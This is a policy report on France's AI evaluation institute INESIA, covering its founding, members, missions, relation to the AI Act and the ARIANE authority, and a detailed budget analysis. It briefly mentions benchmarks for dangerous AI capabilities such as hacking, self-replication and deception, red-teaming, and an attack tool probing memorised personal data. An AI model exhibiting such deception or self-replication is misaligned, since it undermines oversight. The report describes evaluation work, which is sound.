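# France's AI evaluation institute INESIA, its funding, and the €109 billion of AI investment announced in 2025

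## French AI policy and the two announcements of early 2025

The Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) is France's institute for AI evaluation and security. Evaluation here means structured testing of what an AI system can do, how reliably it does so and what harm it could enable. The French government created INESIA on 31 January 2025 from teams at four existing public bodies. Nine days later, the day before an international AI summit in Paris, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, most of it for data centres.

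It is hard to use the two announcements to compare what France puts into building AI with what it puts into testing it. The €109 billion was a total of investment pledges, whereas INESIA is an arrangement between public bodies, and the two have separate histories.

### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore all announced one in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT made general-purpose AI familiar to the public. *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), a note from the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, explains the reasons for these institutes and calls for France to create one. The United Kingdom and the United States had chosen not to restrict developers in advance, and testing gave them a minimum safety net because officials who know what a model can do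 can step in if a risk looks unacceptable. Countries that do regulate also need testing to update their rules as the technology changes.

Staff at these institutes write benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, biology and chemistry, self-replication and deception. They advise companies on red-teaming (attacking a system to find where it fails) and set up test environments for them. They also test the strongest models themselves, which requires access from developers, so the early institutes negotiated this with the companies. The institutes varied in structure and funding. The American institute was part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and had no announced budget. Singapore's was a testing "sandbox" under its digital regulator. The British one had £100 million a year, according to the Institut Montaigne.

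French AI policy developed alongside a series of summits. The British government hosted the first, on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), a report for the French Parliament's technology assessment office (OPECST), the European Union, ten countries including France, and developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral agreed a statement there on safety testing. Under this statement, which had no legal force, companies could submit their most advanced models to governments for tests before release. Governments were to pay for the tests, which bears on INESIA's finances.

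The Seoul summit of May 2024 dealt mostly with the same subject. Sixteen AI companies pledged to adopt safety frameworks, and an international group under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, announced a network to link the institutes. Its members, the EU and nine countries including France, first met in San Francisco that November.

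### What France's advisers had proposed

France therefore joined the network before it had anything called an AI safety institute. Until then, its AI policy had focused mostly on research and adoption. The first phase of the national strategy funded research institutes, and the second, from 2023 to 2025, aimed to spread AI through the economy. The state invested €1.1 billion in the second phase, according to a report by the Cour des comptes, the state auditor, available from the government information site Vie publique.

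The Institut Montaigne had started asking for more in April 2023, before any of the foreign institutes existed. *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* (2023) made ten recommendations, including a €100 million project to develop safe general-purpose AI and two benchmarks for researchers. It proposed state testing only as work for a "future French AI regulator", which would hold a trial run of the audits required by the EU's planned AI Act. The regulator would also work with LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory, to run a sandbox where firms could check their compliance without legal consequences.

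By January 2024 the Institut Montaigne was warning that France was now late. The think tank wanted an AI evaluation centre within six months, built on an existing body. It suggested LNE as the host because the laboratory already had about fifteen people working on AI evaluation. The centre would test frontier models, coordinate the French position on technical standards and help companies comply with the AI Act. The think tank also called for lasting funds to pay for at least ten full-time posts to support companies, and another 40 to 50 to evaluate safety and cybersecurity.

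Milo Rignell's note proposes that Parliament later turn this centre into an independent authority with regulatory powers. Rignell argues that governments want their own countries at the front of AI, so if stronger systems came only with growing risks, ministers would have a reason to play down the risks and cut back on evaluation. An agency that answers directly to the government, such as ANSSI, the state cybersecurity agency, would therefore suit AI less well. The note also cites nuclear safety, where most of the money went on expertise, with a budget of €288 million for the expert institute and €68 million for the regulator. Rignell concedes that the analogy is loose, because AI had no comparable industrial footprint in France.

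The government's own advisers proposed little money for AI evaluation. Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne had announced an AI Commission in September 2023, headed by Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, and the economist Philippe Aghion. According to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, the commission gave Macron 25 proposals on 13 March 2024. Sabatou and colleagues reproduce its cost estimates. Proposal 24, a public and private "ecosystem" for evaluating AI systems in France and Europe, would cost €15 million over five years, or one euro in every 1,800 of the €27 billion programme. That averages €3 million a year, compared with Britain's £100 million. The commission seems to have considered evaluation inexpensive, although the €15 million may not cover all of it, since a separate proposal on open AI systems mentioned third-party evaluation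 and had no cost estimate.

Macron took up the idea in May 2024. DirectIndustry's *France's Plans for AI Evaluation* (2024) reports that he promised a centre that would become one of the largest in the world for evaluating AI models. He also wanted it to host a branch of the European Commission's AI Office and to work with the British and American institutes. The same week, LNE and Inria, the national research institute for computer science, signed an agreement to set it up. LNE's announcement, *AI* (2024), lists three objectives for the centre: research on security risks and evaluation methods, test facilities for companies and administrations, and a recurring international campaign to measure general-purpose models. The French government also included a programme on evaluating advanced AI in its new support measures.

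Stéphane Jourdain, who headed one of LNE's testing divisions, told DirectIndustry that the structure should be in place by the summer, and that there had to be progress before the summit France was due to host in February 2025. He said that LNE's clients decided what to test and mostly wanted to know whether a product performed well, and that without a legal obligation the laboratory could not insist on testing for safety. In May, Macron promised €400 million for nine AI centres of excellence, but the summary of his measures by Sabatou and colleagues gives no figure for the evaluation centre.

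Parliament's technology office, OPECST, adopted its report on 28 November 2024. None of the report's 18 recommendations was for an evaluation institute. The closest was to renew Confiance.ai, a programme on trustworthy AI for industry that had ended that year. The programme had cost €45 million over four years, a third of it from the state. The three rapporteurs were more concerned about the management of AI policy as a whole. They found that the national strategy had no real governance and that the national AI coordinator had only a very small team.

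When the government acted, it had three different pieces of advice. One called for a body of 50 to 60 people that would move towards independence, another called for a €15 million item in a €27 billion plan, and the third, a parliamentary report, set out other priorities.

### From 31 January to 14 February 2025

Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, as InDiplomacy reported. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) quotes the economy ministry as saying that support for innovation must "go hand in hand with anticipation of the possible risks". The ministry tied the institute to the Seoul Declaration, which France had adopted in May 2024, and created no new legal structure for it. *The AI Race* (De Giovanni, 2025), a lawyer's note on the summit, also describes INESIA as fulfilling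 a promise made in Seoul. The timing suggests that France also wanted an institute to show the world's AI ministers, whom it was about to host.

Two state services steer INESIA. One is the SGDSN, the Prime Minister's general secretariat for defence and national security. The other is the DGE, the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, which houses the national AI coordinator.

The staff come from four member bodies. ANSSI, founded by decree in July 2009, protects the state's information systems and reports to the SGDSN, as the chairman of the foreign affairs committee noted at an Assemblée nationale hearing. Inria does public research in computer science. LNE tests many kinds of products and, by its own count, has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over some fifteen years (LNE, 2025). PEReN, the state's expert unit on digital regulation, gives technical help to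 the authorities that oversee online platforms.

INESIA's structure is close to the one the Institut Montaigne had advised against. INESIA has the expertise and includes LNE, but it answers to the government, and ANSSI is one of its members.

INESIA may have been less new than its announcement implied. In December 2024 Guillaume Avrin, the national AI coordinator, had already told ActuIA (2024) that France was the only EU member state in the international network and "thus" had an AI safety institute. He presumably meant the Inria–LNE centre. Yet the government presented INESIA as a first in Europe in the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025). Britain's institute dated from 2023, so the claim can be true only of the European Union, and by Avrin's account France already had an institute under another name. INESIA most likely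 expanded an existing partnership by adding the cybersecurity agency and the digital regulation unit and placing them all under two state services.

On 6 February 2025, France and the United Arab Emirates signed an agreement on a large AI data-centre campus in France. On 9 February, Macron announced a total of €109 billion of AI investment in a television interview. The AI Action Summit, which France co-chaired with India, followed on 10 and 11 February at the Grand Palais in Paris. The first day was a forum for companies, researchers and civil society, and the second was for heads of state and government.

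The change of name from "safety" to "action" was deliberate, though people took time to adjust, and Jourdain was still speaking of a "safety summit" in May 2024. The Bletchley summit had centred on the dangers of the most advanced models. The Paris summit had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, culture, trustworthy AI and global governance. Safety came mainly under trustworthy AI. The Institut Montaigne had hoped for a different focus, perhaps even a "Paris Agreement on AI" based on risk evaluation. Sabatou and colleagues welcomed the wider agenda. They considered existential risk too uncertain to occupy much of a summit, and wanted governments to address harms that AI was already causing.

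The summit's results followed its programme. The French government's list of them includes a comparison of the energy use of more than 200 AI models, a security ranking of AI systems and an OECD challenge on trust in AI. Bouverot, by then Macron's envoy for the summit, had also spoken of a public-interest AI foundation with €2.5 billion over five years. That plan came up at an Assemblée nationale hearing just before the summit.

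Macron used the first day of the summit to court investors. In his speech closing the day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he described the €109 billion as private investment, both foreign and French, and judged it proportionate to recent American announcements given the size of the two countries. He said France had 35 sites ready for data centres and plentiful low-carbon electricity from nuclear power, adding "plug, baby, plug". He promised faster permits and simpler rules, and called the summit a wake-up call for Europe. He left regulation and the protection of the public interest for the next day's talks with other leaders. He did not mention INESIA, which had been created ten days earlier.

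France still had no budget for 2025 when the two announcements were made. The National Assembly had brought down Michel Barnier's government in December 2024, and the 2025 budget law dates from 14 February, two weeks after INESIA's creation and three days after the summit closed. By Macron's description, the €109 billion was private money and did not depend on that law. The law mattered a good deal to INESIA's member bodies, which draw on public funds.

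## How INESIA is organised

### Legal form

INESIA has official missions and two state services in charge of it, but it has no legal personality. In law, it is only the bodies that take part in it. Fabien Le Voyer, who directs the AI programme at Inria, explained this around the time of the Paris summit in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025).

INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot sign contracts, own property, employ people or go to court in its own name. When its work requires software, computing time or another engineer, one of the participating bodies has to buy or hire what is needed. Inria and LNE are public establishments with their own legal personality, so they sign for themselves. ANSSI and PEReN are services of the State and sign on its behalf.

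Many parts of the French government lack legal personality, so INESIA's lack of it does not explain much by itself. ANSSI has no legal personality separate from the State's, but it has a founding decree, a head (Vincent Strubel) and staff, and it can buy what it needs. In August 2026 it sought bids for an outside review of its approach to future AI evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026).

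INESIA is probably best understood as a joint programme with a permanent name. It can hold a conference and represent France among foreign institutes, but the people who do its work have other employers. Neither Le Voyer nor LNE mentions a founding decree, a director or an office in describing the launch. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, which covers INESIA's conference of 7 December 2026, doesn't mention them either. None of these accounts gives a headcount. The Institut Montaigne had asked for 50 to 60 posts.

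INESIA has no legal personality, so any dedicated funding has to pass through a member body or another part of the State. Such funding is possible, because a state service can have its own line in the budget without legal personality.

### The two steering services

Two services steer INESIA, the SGDSN and the DGE. The SGDSN coordinates defence and security policy, so it deals with AI mostly as a source of threats, while the DGE makes policy for companies and deals with AI mostly as an industry to build up. The Sénat puts the SGDSN's payment credits for 2026 at €318 million, which covers ANSSI and other services.

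The SGDSN and the DGE have varying degrees of control over the member bodies. The SGDSN can give ANSSI instructions directly. PEReN is based at the economy ministry, to which the DGE also belongs. Inria and LNE have their own management under ministerial supervision, so steering them presumably depends more on agreement and project funding. Inria, at least, was used to working this way. Le Voyer said that it had had bilateral agreements with the other three members for several years, and that they had been working together on evaluation for over a year when INESIA was launched.

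Le Voyer, LNE and ANSSI all name the steering services, but none describes how a task passes from those services to a member body. Two pieces of work give some idea of how this happens.

INESIA presented its cybersecurity work at its December 2026 conference. ANSSI, Inria and PEReN wrote a technical report on how to evaluate AI in cybersecurity, and the SGDSN published it on its website. According to ANSSI, INESIA's security work feeds into recommendations on protecting information systems, including advice on the use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). It also helps the state detect foreign manipulation of information. For the cybersecurity work, the members with the relevant skills did the testing, and the result went back to the SGDSN and its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, which could turn it into advice. The SGDSN probably asked for the work too, although ANSSI does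 not say so.

The other is a leaderboard ranking AI models by performance, which Inria was preparing for the Paris summit. It was to use new benchmarks in French, including one with questions from the baccalauréat, the school-leaving exam. Inria's partners were LNE, the DGE's national AI coordination, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and GENCI, which runs France's supercomputing programme for research. Le Voyer did not list the SGDSN or ANSSI among them.

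The services that steer INESIA seem to divide its work, with the SGDSN overseeing security and the DGE overseeing performance comparisons. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from only two cases, and Inria took part in both.

It can also be hard to tell INESIA's work from its members' own. On the day of the December conference, Inria, ANSSI and PEReN published a testing tool called PANAME with the CNIL, the French data protection authority. Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, describes it as a free, open-source library that attacks an AI model to check whether it has memorised personal data. PANAME is an AI evaluation tool, and three of INESIA's four members worked on it, but the CNIL is not a member. Because INESIA has no staff or contracts of its own, a joint project may count as its work only if the partners choose to present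 it that way.

### What each member brings

LNE has the longest record in testing. Its 1,500 evaluations come to about 100 a year, and LNE says they covered language processing, image processing and robotics. Most of them must date from before ChatGPT. The figure is good evidence that LNE knows how to design a test, choose the data and compare results fairly, but much weaker evidence of experience with the dangerous capabilities of the most advanced models. Within INESIA, LNE is best suited to work on the reliability and performance of AI systems, as with the leaderboard. It did not help write the cybersecurity report.

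Inria contributes research. In 2018, the state put it in charge of coordinating research for the national AI strategy. It also leads a France 2030 programme with two other public research bodies, the CEA and the CNRS, that funds projects on trustworthy AI and other subjects. Its most direct experience of testing other people's systems comes from RegalIA, a project it started in 2020. RegalIA's researchers build tools to detect how the algorithms of large platforms such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. Public authorities, including the Cour des comptes, have asked for the project's expertise.

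Within INESIA, Inria was to lead a national research programme on AI evaluation and bring in scientists from universities and other institutes. In September 2026, almost twenty months after INESIA's launch, Inria announced a €13.5 million programme of this kind, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). LaLIST does not mention INESIA, but this is very likely the programme Le Voyer had in mind, since Inria runs it as the state's "programme agency" for digital research, the role he had cited.

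ANSSI's work on AI grew out of its work protecting computer systems. ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* lists its publications, including security recommendations for generative AI and design principles for systems built on language models. For the Paris summit, ANSSI (2025) organised a crisis exercise at the Campus Cyber. In both of the exercise's scenarios, an attacker had compromised the AI supply chain (the outside software, models and data that go into an AI system). ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* reports 250 participants, who used eleven guiding questions to discuss how to respond.

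All of this concerned attacks on AI systems. Within INESIA, ANSSI also studies how far an AI model can help someone attack a computer system. The skills overlap, but the tests are different, and ANSSI may still be settling its methods. According to La Lettre, ANSSI was facing heavy demand to assess products that contain AI when it issued its tender for an outside opinion.

PEReN's role is less clear. Its work on online platforms, including with RegalIA, helps prepare it for testing commercial AI models, because both often require working out how a system behaves without seeing inside it. PEReN co-wrote the cybersecurity report and took part in PANAME. Supporting regulators would also suit it, but neither Le Voyer nor ANSSI says which member leads that work.

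### Missions and plans

LNE lists three official missions for INESIA: to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, to secure advanced models, and to support regulation. Le Voyer's slightly different version includes the research programme as a mission, and he says that INESIA should create new benchmarks where none exist, for example in French.

The emphasis has since moved towards security. In early 2025 the foreword to the dossier of the *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* presented INESIA as one of the resources needed to create trust in AI. National security was already in the founding announcement, but as one aim among several. By December 2026 it was the subject of all the work that ANSSI reported from the conference, which fell into four areas:

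- **Cybersecurity:** how far a model can contribute to an attack on an information system.
- **AI agents:** ANSSI gives the same description here as for cybersecurity, word for word, presumably by mistake.
- **Chemical, biological and related risks:** how much sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry models share.
- **Manipulation of information:** how models position themselves towards competing accounts in public debate.

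None of the four members specialises in biology or chemistry, so INESIA presumably relied on the national security experts who, according to ANSSI, also took part. The loose structure may be an advantage here, since INESIA can bring in specialists from elsewhere in the state without changing any statute.

INESIA also presented its priorities for 2027 at the conference. It plans to strengthen its evaluation methods and develop "sovereign" skills in adversarial methods, meaning that France should have its own people who can attack a model to find its weaknesses. It also wants to follow up on the diagnosis of AI incidents, work more closely with other French evaluators and do more technical work with foreign institutes. ANSSI's account of these priorities gives no deadlines, budgets or member body responsible for each, so an outsider would find it hard to judge at the end of 2027 whether INESIA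 had met them.

### The AI Act and the international network

In Le Voyer's view, one major difference between INESIA and the other AI safety institutes was that INESIA works within a regulatory framework, the EU's AI Act. The institute was therefore to cover every kind of AI system the Act regulates, from older, simpler ones to the most advanced models.

He referred in particular to Articles 8 to 15, which contain the requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use to select job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. Providers of these systems have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, inform users and allow for human oversight. Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not specify what score on which test would be enough. INESIA was to contribute metrics, methods and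 test protocols for the whole range of obligations.

INESIA provides technical support and has no enforcement powers. It cannot fine a company or order a product off the market, and it could hardly take any legal decision without a legal basis of its own. National authorities enforce the rules on high-risk systems, while the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. The work INESIA presented in December 2026 mostly concerned advanced models, whose main regulator is the Commission, whereas the articles that Le Voyer cited mostly concern other products. However, ANSSI says the security work supports the application of the AI Act at European level.

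INESIA represents France in the international network of AI safety institutes, and Le Voyer called it France's contribution to that network. In his view, the purpose was for institutes in different countries to run joint experiments, apply the same benchmarks to the same models and interpret the results together. Comparing results across cultures matters for subjects such as bias, where a test written in one country may miss what people in another would notice.

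France was already taking part in this work when INESIA began. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom had led a joint exercise to test models in several languages, and France supplied data for the cybersecurity tests, InDiplomacy reported. France joined the network before INESIA existed, so membership does not seem to have required any particular legal form.

### ARIANE, the state's new digital authority

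Reports on France's 2027 budget also mention ARIANE, the *Autorité de référence de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique de l'État* (roughly, the state's reference authority for AI and digital technology). This public body is mainly an IT department for the government, rather than a regulator or a rival to INESIA.

Concern about cyberattacks prompted the plan. On 30 April 2026 the Prime Minister announced measures to protect the state's infrastructure, including a national authority for digital technology and AI, as a speaker recalled at a later hearing of the Assemblée nationale. The government chose to convert an existing body, the interministerial digital directorate (DINUM), into this authority. In June it appointed Walter Arnaud to head DINUM. He had been deputy to the director for defence industry at the state's arms procurement agency, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Refonte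 au plus haut niveau de la DSI de l'Etat*.

A decree of 26 November 2026 turns DINUM into ARIANE from 1 January 2027. The IT consultancy SFEIR's *Ariane succède à la DINUM* (2026) describes ARIANE as a central government directorate under the Prime Minister, with 21 missions. The directorate is responsible for the consistency of the state's unclassified information systems and writes the state's technical policy on digital technology and AI. It also covers data, purchasing policy and the sharing of IT systems between ministries. Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems* lists better and more reliable shared services among ARIANE's main aims.

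ARIANE can now require ministries to use its tools. Its director lists shared digital services, and ministries must use them for the needs they cover. A ministry can ask for an exemption if a shared tool does not meet its security, confidentiality or availability requirements. The director decides on the request, gives reasons and sets a time limit.

Unlike INESIA, ARIANE has a decree and 21 missions, but its resources are less clear than its powers. According to SFEIR, its staffing could still change before January. Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, found no article devoted to AI in the draft budget for 2027. The €655 million that the Prime Minister had promised in June did not clearly appear there either. ARIANE's funding therefore seems almost as hard to find in the budget as INESIA's.

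SFEIR's account of the decree does not mention ARIANE controlling INESIA or taking over any of INESIA's work. ARIANE deals with the AI that the state uses, while INESIA studies what AI systems can do, whoever uses them. ARIANE also covers only unclassified systems, and some of INESIA's subjects, such as chemical and biological risks, are national security matters that have little to do with government IT.

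ANSSI does connect the two. ARIANE's technical policy has to include ANSSI's security requirements, and DINUM's *Doctrine IA n°2* (2026) is a first example. Issued on 3 December with ANSSI's support, it sets 20 rules for using AI to write government software, 17 of them compulsory. A human must approve every change to the shared code. Administrations must isolate the environment in which an AI agent runs, and they may never rely only on instructions to the agent to keep a system secure. ARIANE takes over these rules from January.

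ANSSI says that INESIA's research feeds into its recommendations on deploying AI agents. If so, although INESIA can only advise, its findings from testing agents could reach every ministry as binding rules, through ANSSI and then ARIANE.

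## How INESIA's work is paid for

INESIA's four members pay for its work out of their own budgets, and France 2030, the state's multi-year investment plan, funds some related research. INESIA's cost is therefore spread across several parts of the French budget, mostly under headings that have little to do with AI.

### How money reaches a French public body

An organic law of 2001, known as the LOLF, sets the rules for the state budget. Parliament votes money by mission, a broad area of public policy. Each mission contains programmes, and the official who manages a programme has to stay within its budget. Each programme is divided into actions, which show in more detail what the money is for, but the manager can move money between them during the year.

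The SGDSN and ANSSI get their money from the mission "Direction de l'action du Gouvernement", which funds the Prime Minister's services and ten independent authorities. The *Projet annuel de performances*, an annex to the 2026 budget bill, explains the mission's budget. Programme 129, one of the mission's two programmes, has nine actions, on subjects including European policy, drugs and the Légion d'honneur. Action 2, the coordination of security and defence, pays for the SGDSN and the services attached to it. It also pays for the GIC, which carries out phone taps and other surveillance for the intelligence services, and for the "special funds" that finance secret intelligence operations.

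The budget states every amount both as commitment authorisations, which limit what the state may commit to spending, and as payment credits, which limit what it may pay out that year. If ANSSI signed a three-year software contract for €3 million, it would need €3 million in commitment authorisations at the start and perhaps €1 million in payment credits each year. The budget figures below are payment credits.

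The budget also separates staff pay ("titre 2") from everything else. A manager may spend money budgeted for pay on other things, but not the reverse. Parliament also caps the number of jobs, measured in full-time equivalents over the year. Someone who works 80% of full time all year counts as 0.8, and someone who works 80% for three months counts as 0.2. A service can therefore have enough money for new computers but no right to hire an engineer to use them. INESIA's work depends mostly on skilled staff, so the job cap probably limits it more than the equipment budget does.

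Public establishments such as Inria and LNE, by contrast, are "operators" of the state. They have their own boards and budgets, and a ministry pays them a lump-sum subsidy. The size of the subsidy is a poor guide to how an operator uses it. In *Direction de l'action du Gouvernement*, their opinion on the 2026 budget bill, senators Cadic and Vallet (2025) give the example of the IHEDN, a defence studies institute. Its subsidy was to fall from €7.2 million to €6.7 million while its staff grew from 68 to 74 because it was taking on more apprentices.

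France 2030 is separate from the ordinary ministry budgets. The SGPI, an office under the Prime Minister, runs the plan, and various operators distribute the money. The main operator for research and higher education is the national research agency (ANR), according to its *Des Programmes d'investissements d'avenir (PIA) à France 2030* (2026). Inria can also help distribute funding. Its programme agency for digital research and the public investment bank Bpifrance run a call for AI projects on the state's behalf, according to France 2030's *28 nouveaux lauréats de l'Appel à projets « Pionniers de l'IA »*.

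### What pays for each member

The SGDSN pays ANSSI's staff under action 2 of programme 129, and the agency has a separate amount for its other costs. PEReN is a service of the economy ministry, which covers its costs from its own budget. Inria receives a subsidy from the research budget and project money from France 2030, the EU and other sources. LNE receives public funding and also sells tests to clients.

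ANSSI, Inria and PEReN wrote INESIA's technical report on cybersecurity together, so the money for their staff's time came from three parts of the state budget. None of the three bodies needed a special grant. The total cost is hard to calculate because an ANSSI engineer's time is recorded under defence coordination and an Inria researcher's under public research.

The statement that INESIA has no dedicated funding could mean that it has no budget line of its own, that its members received no new money when they took on the work, or that outsiders cannot identify what the members spend on it. These claims are independent. For example, the government could have raised ANSSI's budget to pay for AI testing without giving INESIA a line, or created a line by relabelling money that ANSSI already had.

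### The missing budget line

Like INESIA, Viginum, the SGDSN service that detects foreign manipulation of information online, has no legal personality, but the government gives a figure for its non-staff costs every year. The figure for 2026 was €2.6 million.

Cadic and Vallet's November 2025 opinion for the Sénat's foreign affairs and defence committee includes a table of the SGDSN's credits, based on the government's answers to a questionnaire. The table has rows for ANSSI, Viginum, OSIIC (the operator of the state's classified information systems) and the rest of the SGDSN, but no row for INESIA under either the 2025 budget law or the 2026 bill.

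The French government's annex to the 2026 bill leaves INESIA out of its overview of the SGDSN, although it introduces ANSSI, OSIIC and Viginum there with the decrees that created them. The four operators under programme 129 are the Légion d'honneur, the IHEDN, the school for senior civil servants and a drugs observatory. INESIA cannot be an operator because it has no legal personality.

The senators' figures for the 2025 budget law have no row for INESIA, and timing doesn't seem to fully explain the absence. The government drafted the bill in autumn 2024, before INESIA existed, but the law dates from two weeks after INESIA's creation, and the senators published their figures nine months after the law.

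The evidence for 2027 is weaker. Boero noted that the budget bill has no article on AI, but this proves little, because articles mainly set legal rules and overall amounts. The credits of a small service like INESIA would appear in the annexes, and it would not need an article to be funded, just as Viginum does not need one for its €2.6 million.

Any money for INESIA from the DGE, its other steering body, would be in the economy ministry's budget, outside programme 129. ANSSI gave no budget when it presented INESIA's plans for 2027, which would have been an obvious place to mention a DGE budget line if there were one. The SGDSN had no budget line for INESIA in 2025 and has none in the 2026 bill. There is probably none at the DGE or for 2027 either, though the evidence for this is only indirect.

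### New money for the members

ANSSI was already short of money when INESIA began. For 2025 it had asked for €35 million in non-staff funding and 60 more posts, mainly to prepare for NIS 2, an EU cybersecurity directive that would extend ANSSI's oversight from about 500 operators to some 15,000 companies. In November 2024, *Direction de l'action du Gouvernement* (Cadic and Vallet, 2024), an opinion on the 2025 budget bill, reported that the agency would get €27 million and no extra posts, and would have to delay several projects, including an AI laboratory. Ten weeks later, the government made ANSSI one of INESIA's four members.

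Credits for security and defence coordination (action 2) fell from €438 million in 2024 to €425 million in the first 2025 bill, then to €406 million in the final budget law of February 2025. The table shows the SGDSN's part in millions of euros. Cadic and Vallet give totals without pay for 2024 and the 2025 bill, so the table adds pay to those totals to make the columns comparable.

| SGDSN payment credits (€ million) | 2024 law | 2025 bill | 2025 law | 2026 bill |
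|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, all services | 92.5 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 103.9 |
| ANSSI, other costs | 30.7 | 27.2 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| OSIIC, other costs | 33.6 | 31.4 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| Viginum, other costs | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Rest of the SGDSN, other costs | 156.7 | 154.9 | 144.7 | 154.9 |
| **Total** | **315.8** | **307.6** | **294.9** | **317.8** |

In INESIA's first year, the SGDSN had €21 million less than in 2024, and ANSSI's non-staff funding was about an eighth lower. Part of ANSSI's decrease may have been due to the end of the Paris Olympics, since the agency had spent €12 million on the Games and used 30% of its capacity to protect them. The cut still left little money for a new activity.

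Well before the SGDSN gave evidence to the Sénat in November 2025, it was clear that its pay budget would not cover all its staff for the full year. The government added €5 million for pay and let the SGDSN take on 30 more people. It also released €18 million in frozen funds and provided another €12.4 million for ANSSI, OSIIC, Viginum and the GIC. According to Cadic and Vallet, this money went partly to shared intelligence technology and classified communications. ANSSI's director general told them that the money had also kept some infrastructure projects from being postponed. AI evaluation is not among the reasons given for any of these top-ups.

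The 2026 bill gives the SGDSN €23 million more than the 2025 law, but only €2 million more than in 2024, which is less than inflation over the two years. Even less is left for INESIA. Non-staff credits rose by €10.2 million, while those for the intelligence services' shared technical capabilities rose by €10.4 million. The cut to the IHEDN's subsidy saved €0.5 million, which leaves about €0.3 million for all other changes. ANSSI's own non-staff credits did not change.

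The pay budget had more room, as it rose by €12.7 million. ANSSI's posts were due to rise from 656 at the start of 2025 to 668 in 2026. Cadic and Vallet connect the extra posts with the national cybersecurity strategy and NIS 2, but some of the twelve people could well work on AI. A post at the SGDSN costs about €90,000 a year in pay, so all twelve would cost around €1.1 million. To put more than that into INESIA, ANSSI would have to take people off other work.

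All the 2026 figures are amounts the government requested. When the senators wrote, the Assemblée nationale had rejected the budget bill and France did not yet have a 2026 budget. The 2025 law gave security and defence coordination €19 million less than the initial bill had proposed. A similar cut in 2026 would have removed most of the planned €25 million increase to €431 million. The bill is therefore better evidence of the government's priorities than of what ANSSI had to spend.

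Funding for security and defence coordination (Action 2) could grow by about €30 million in 2027 without the SGDSN receiving any of the increase. Action 2 includes the special funds, which were €67 million in the 2026 bill and should come close to €100 million in 2027, according to Intelligence Online's *Le budget des fonds spéciaux approche les 100 millions d'euros pour 2027* (2026). New posts are also scarce. La Lettre's *Cyber : le compte-gouttes des créations de postes* (2026) reports that the government was struggling to strengthen the state's cyber services after a year of serious intrusions.

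The government did set aside money for AI in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced €200 million from France 2030, and on 4 December the economy ministry explained how the money would be spent. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : 130 M€ fléchés vers l'IA défensive* (2026) puts the share for AI at €130 million. The money is meant to fund largely automated security centres, safer software development, better monitoring of government systems, and autonomous tools that look for flaws in software.

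In these uses, AI is a tool for defenders, whereas INESIA tests what AI models can do. The two overlap because a model that can find flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, and INESIA measures that ability. ANSSI may gain useful skills or tools from the plan. But the €130 million, like other cybersecurity spending, is not INESIA's money, and counting it would greatly overstate the institute's funding.

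"No new money" therefore describes the SGDSN's contribution well for 2025 but may be slightly too strong for 2026. It stopped being true of Inria's contribution in September 2026, when Inria launched a research programme on AI evaluation.

### The €13.5 million research programme

Inria's programme has €13.5 million from France 2030 to study how to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. It is subtitled as a scientific roadmap for "l'évaluation et la sécurité" of AI, a phrase that also appears in INESIA's name. LaLIST, a French research information service, reports the total but doesn't give the programme's duration or list its projects or recipients.

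The evaluation programme's €13.5 million is hard to interpret without knowing how many years it covers. It would come to about €2.3 million a year over six years, or €3.4 million a year over four. Either amount is small compared with the budget of the national AI research programme that CEA, the CNRS and Inria launched in March 2024, which has €73 million over six years, or about €12 million a year, according to CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024). That programme may also pay for some work on evaluation, since trustworthy AI is among its subjects.

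France 2030 has also paid for a programme on the environmental footprint of digital technology. SGPI and Inria's *France 2030 : lancement d'un programme de recherche pour un numérique écoresponsable* (2026) announced in June 2026 that its budget is €25 million, almost twice what Inria received for evaluation. Inria's funding is roughly what the AI Commission suggested for an evaluation ecosystem two and a half years earlier, in 2024, when it estimated €15 million over five years, though the match may be a coincidence.

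Inria's evaluation programme is probably the one Le Voyer had promised for INESIA, but the link seems informal. Strictly, INESIA would have dedicated funding only if a funding decision assigned the money to it by name, and there is no sign of such a decision in LaLIST's notice.

Inria would receive the money with or without a formal link, so a link would mainly affect who chooses the research. If the SGDSN and the DGE helped set the topics, they could ask for methods that INESIA's testers need, such as better ways to measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. Without their input, Inria and university researchers might produce good science that reaches the testers late or not at all.

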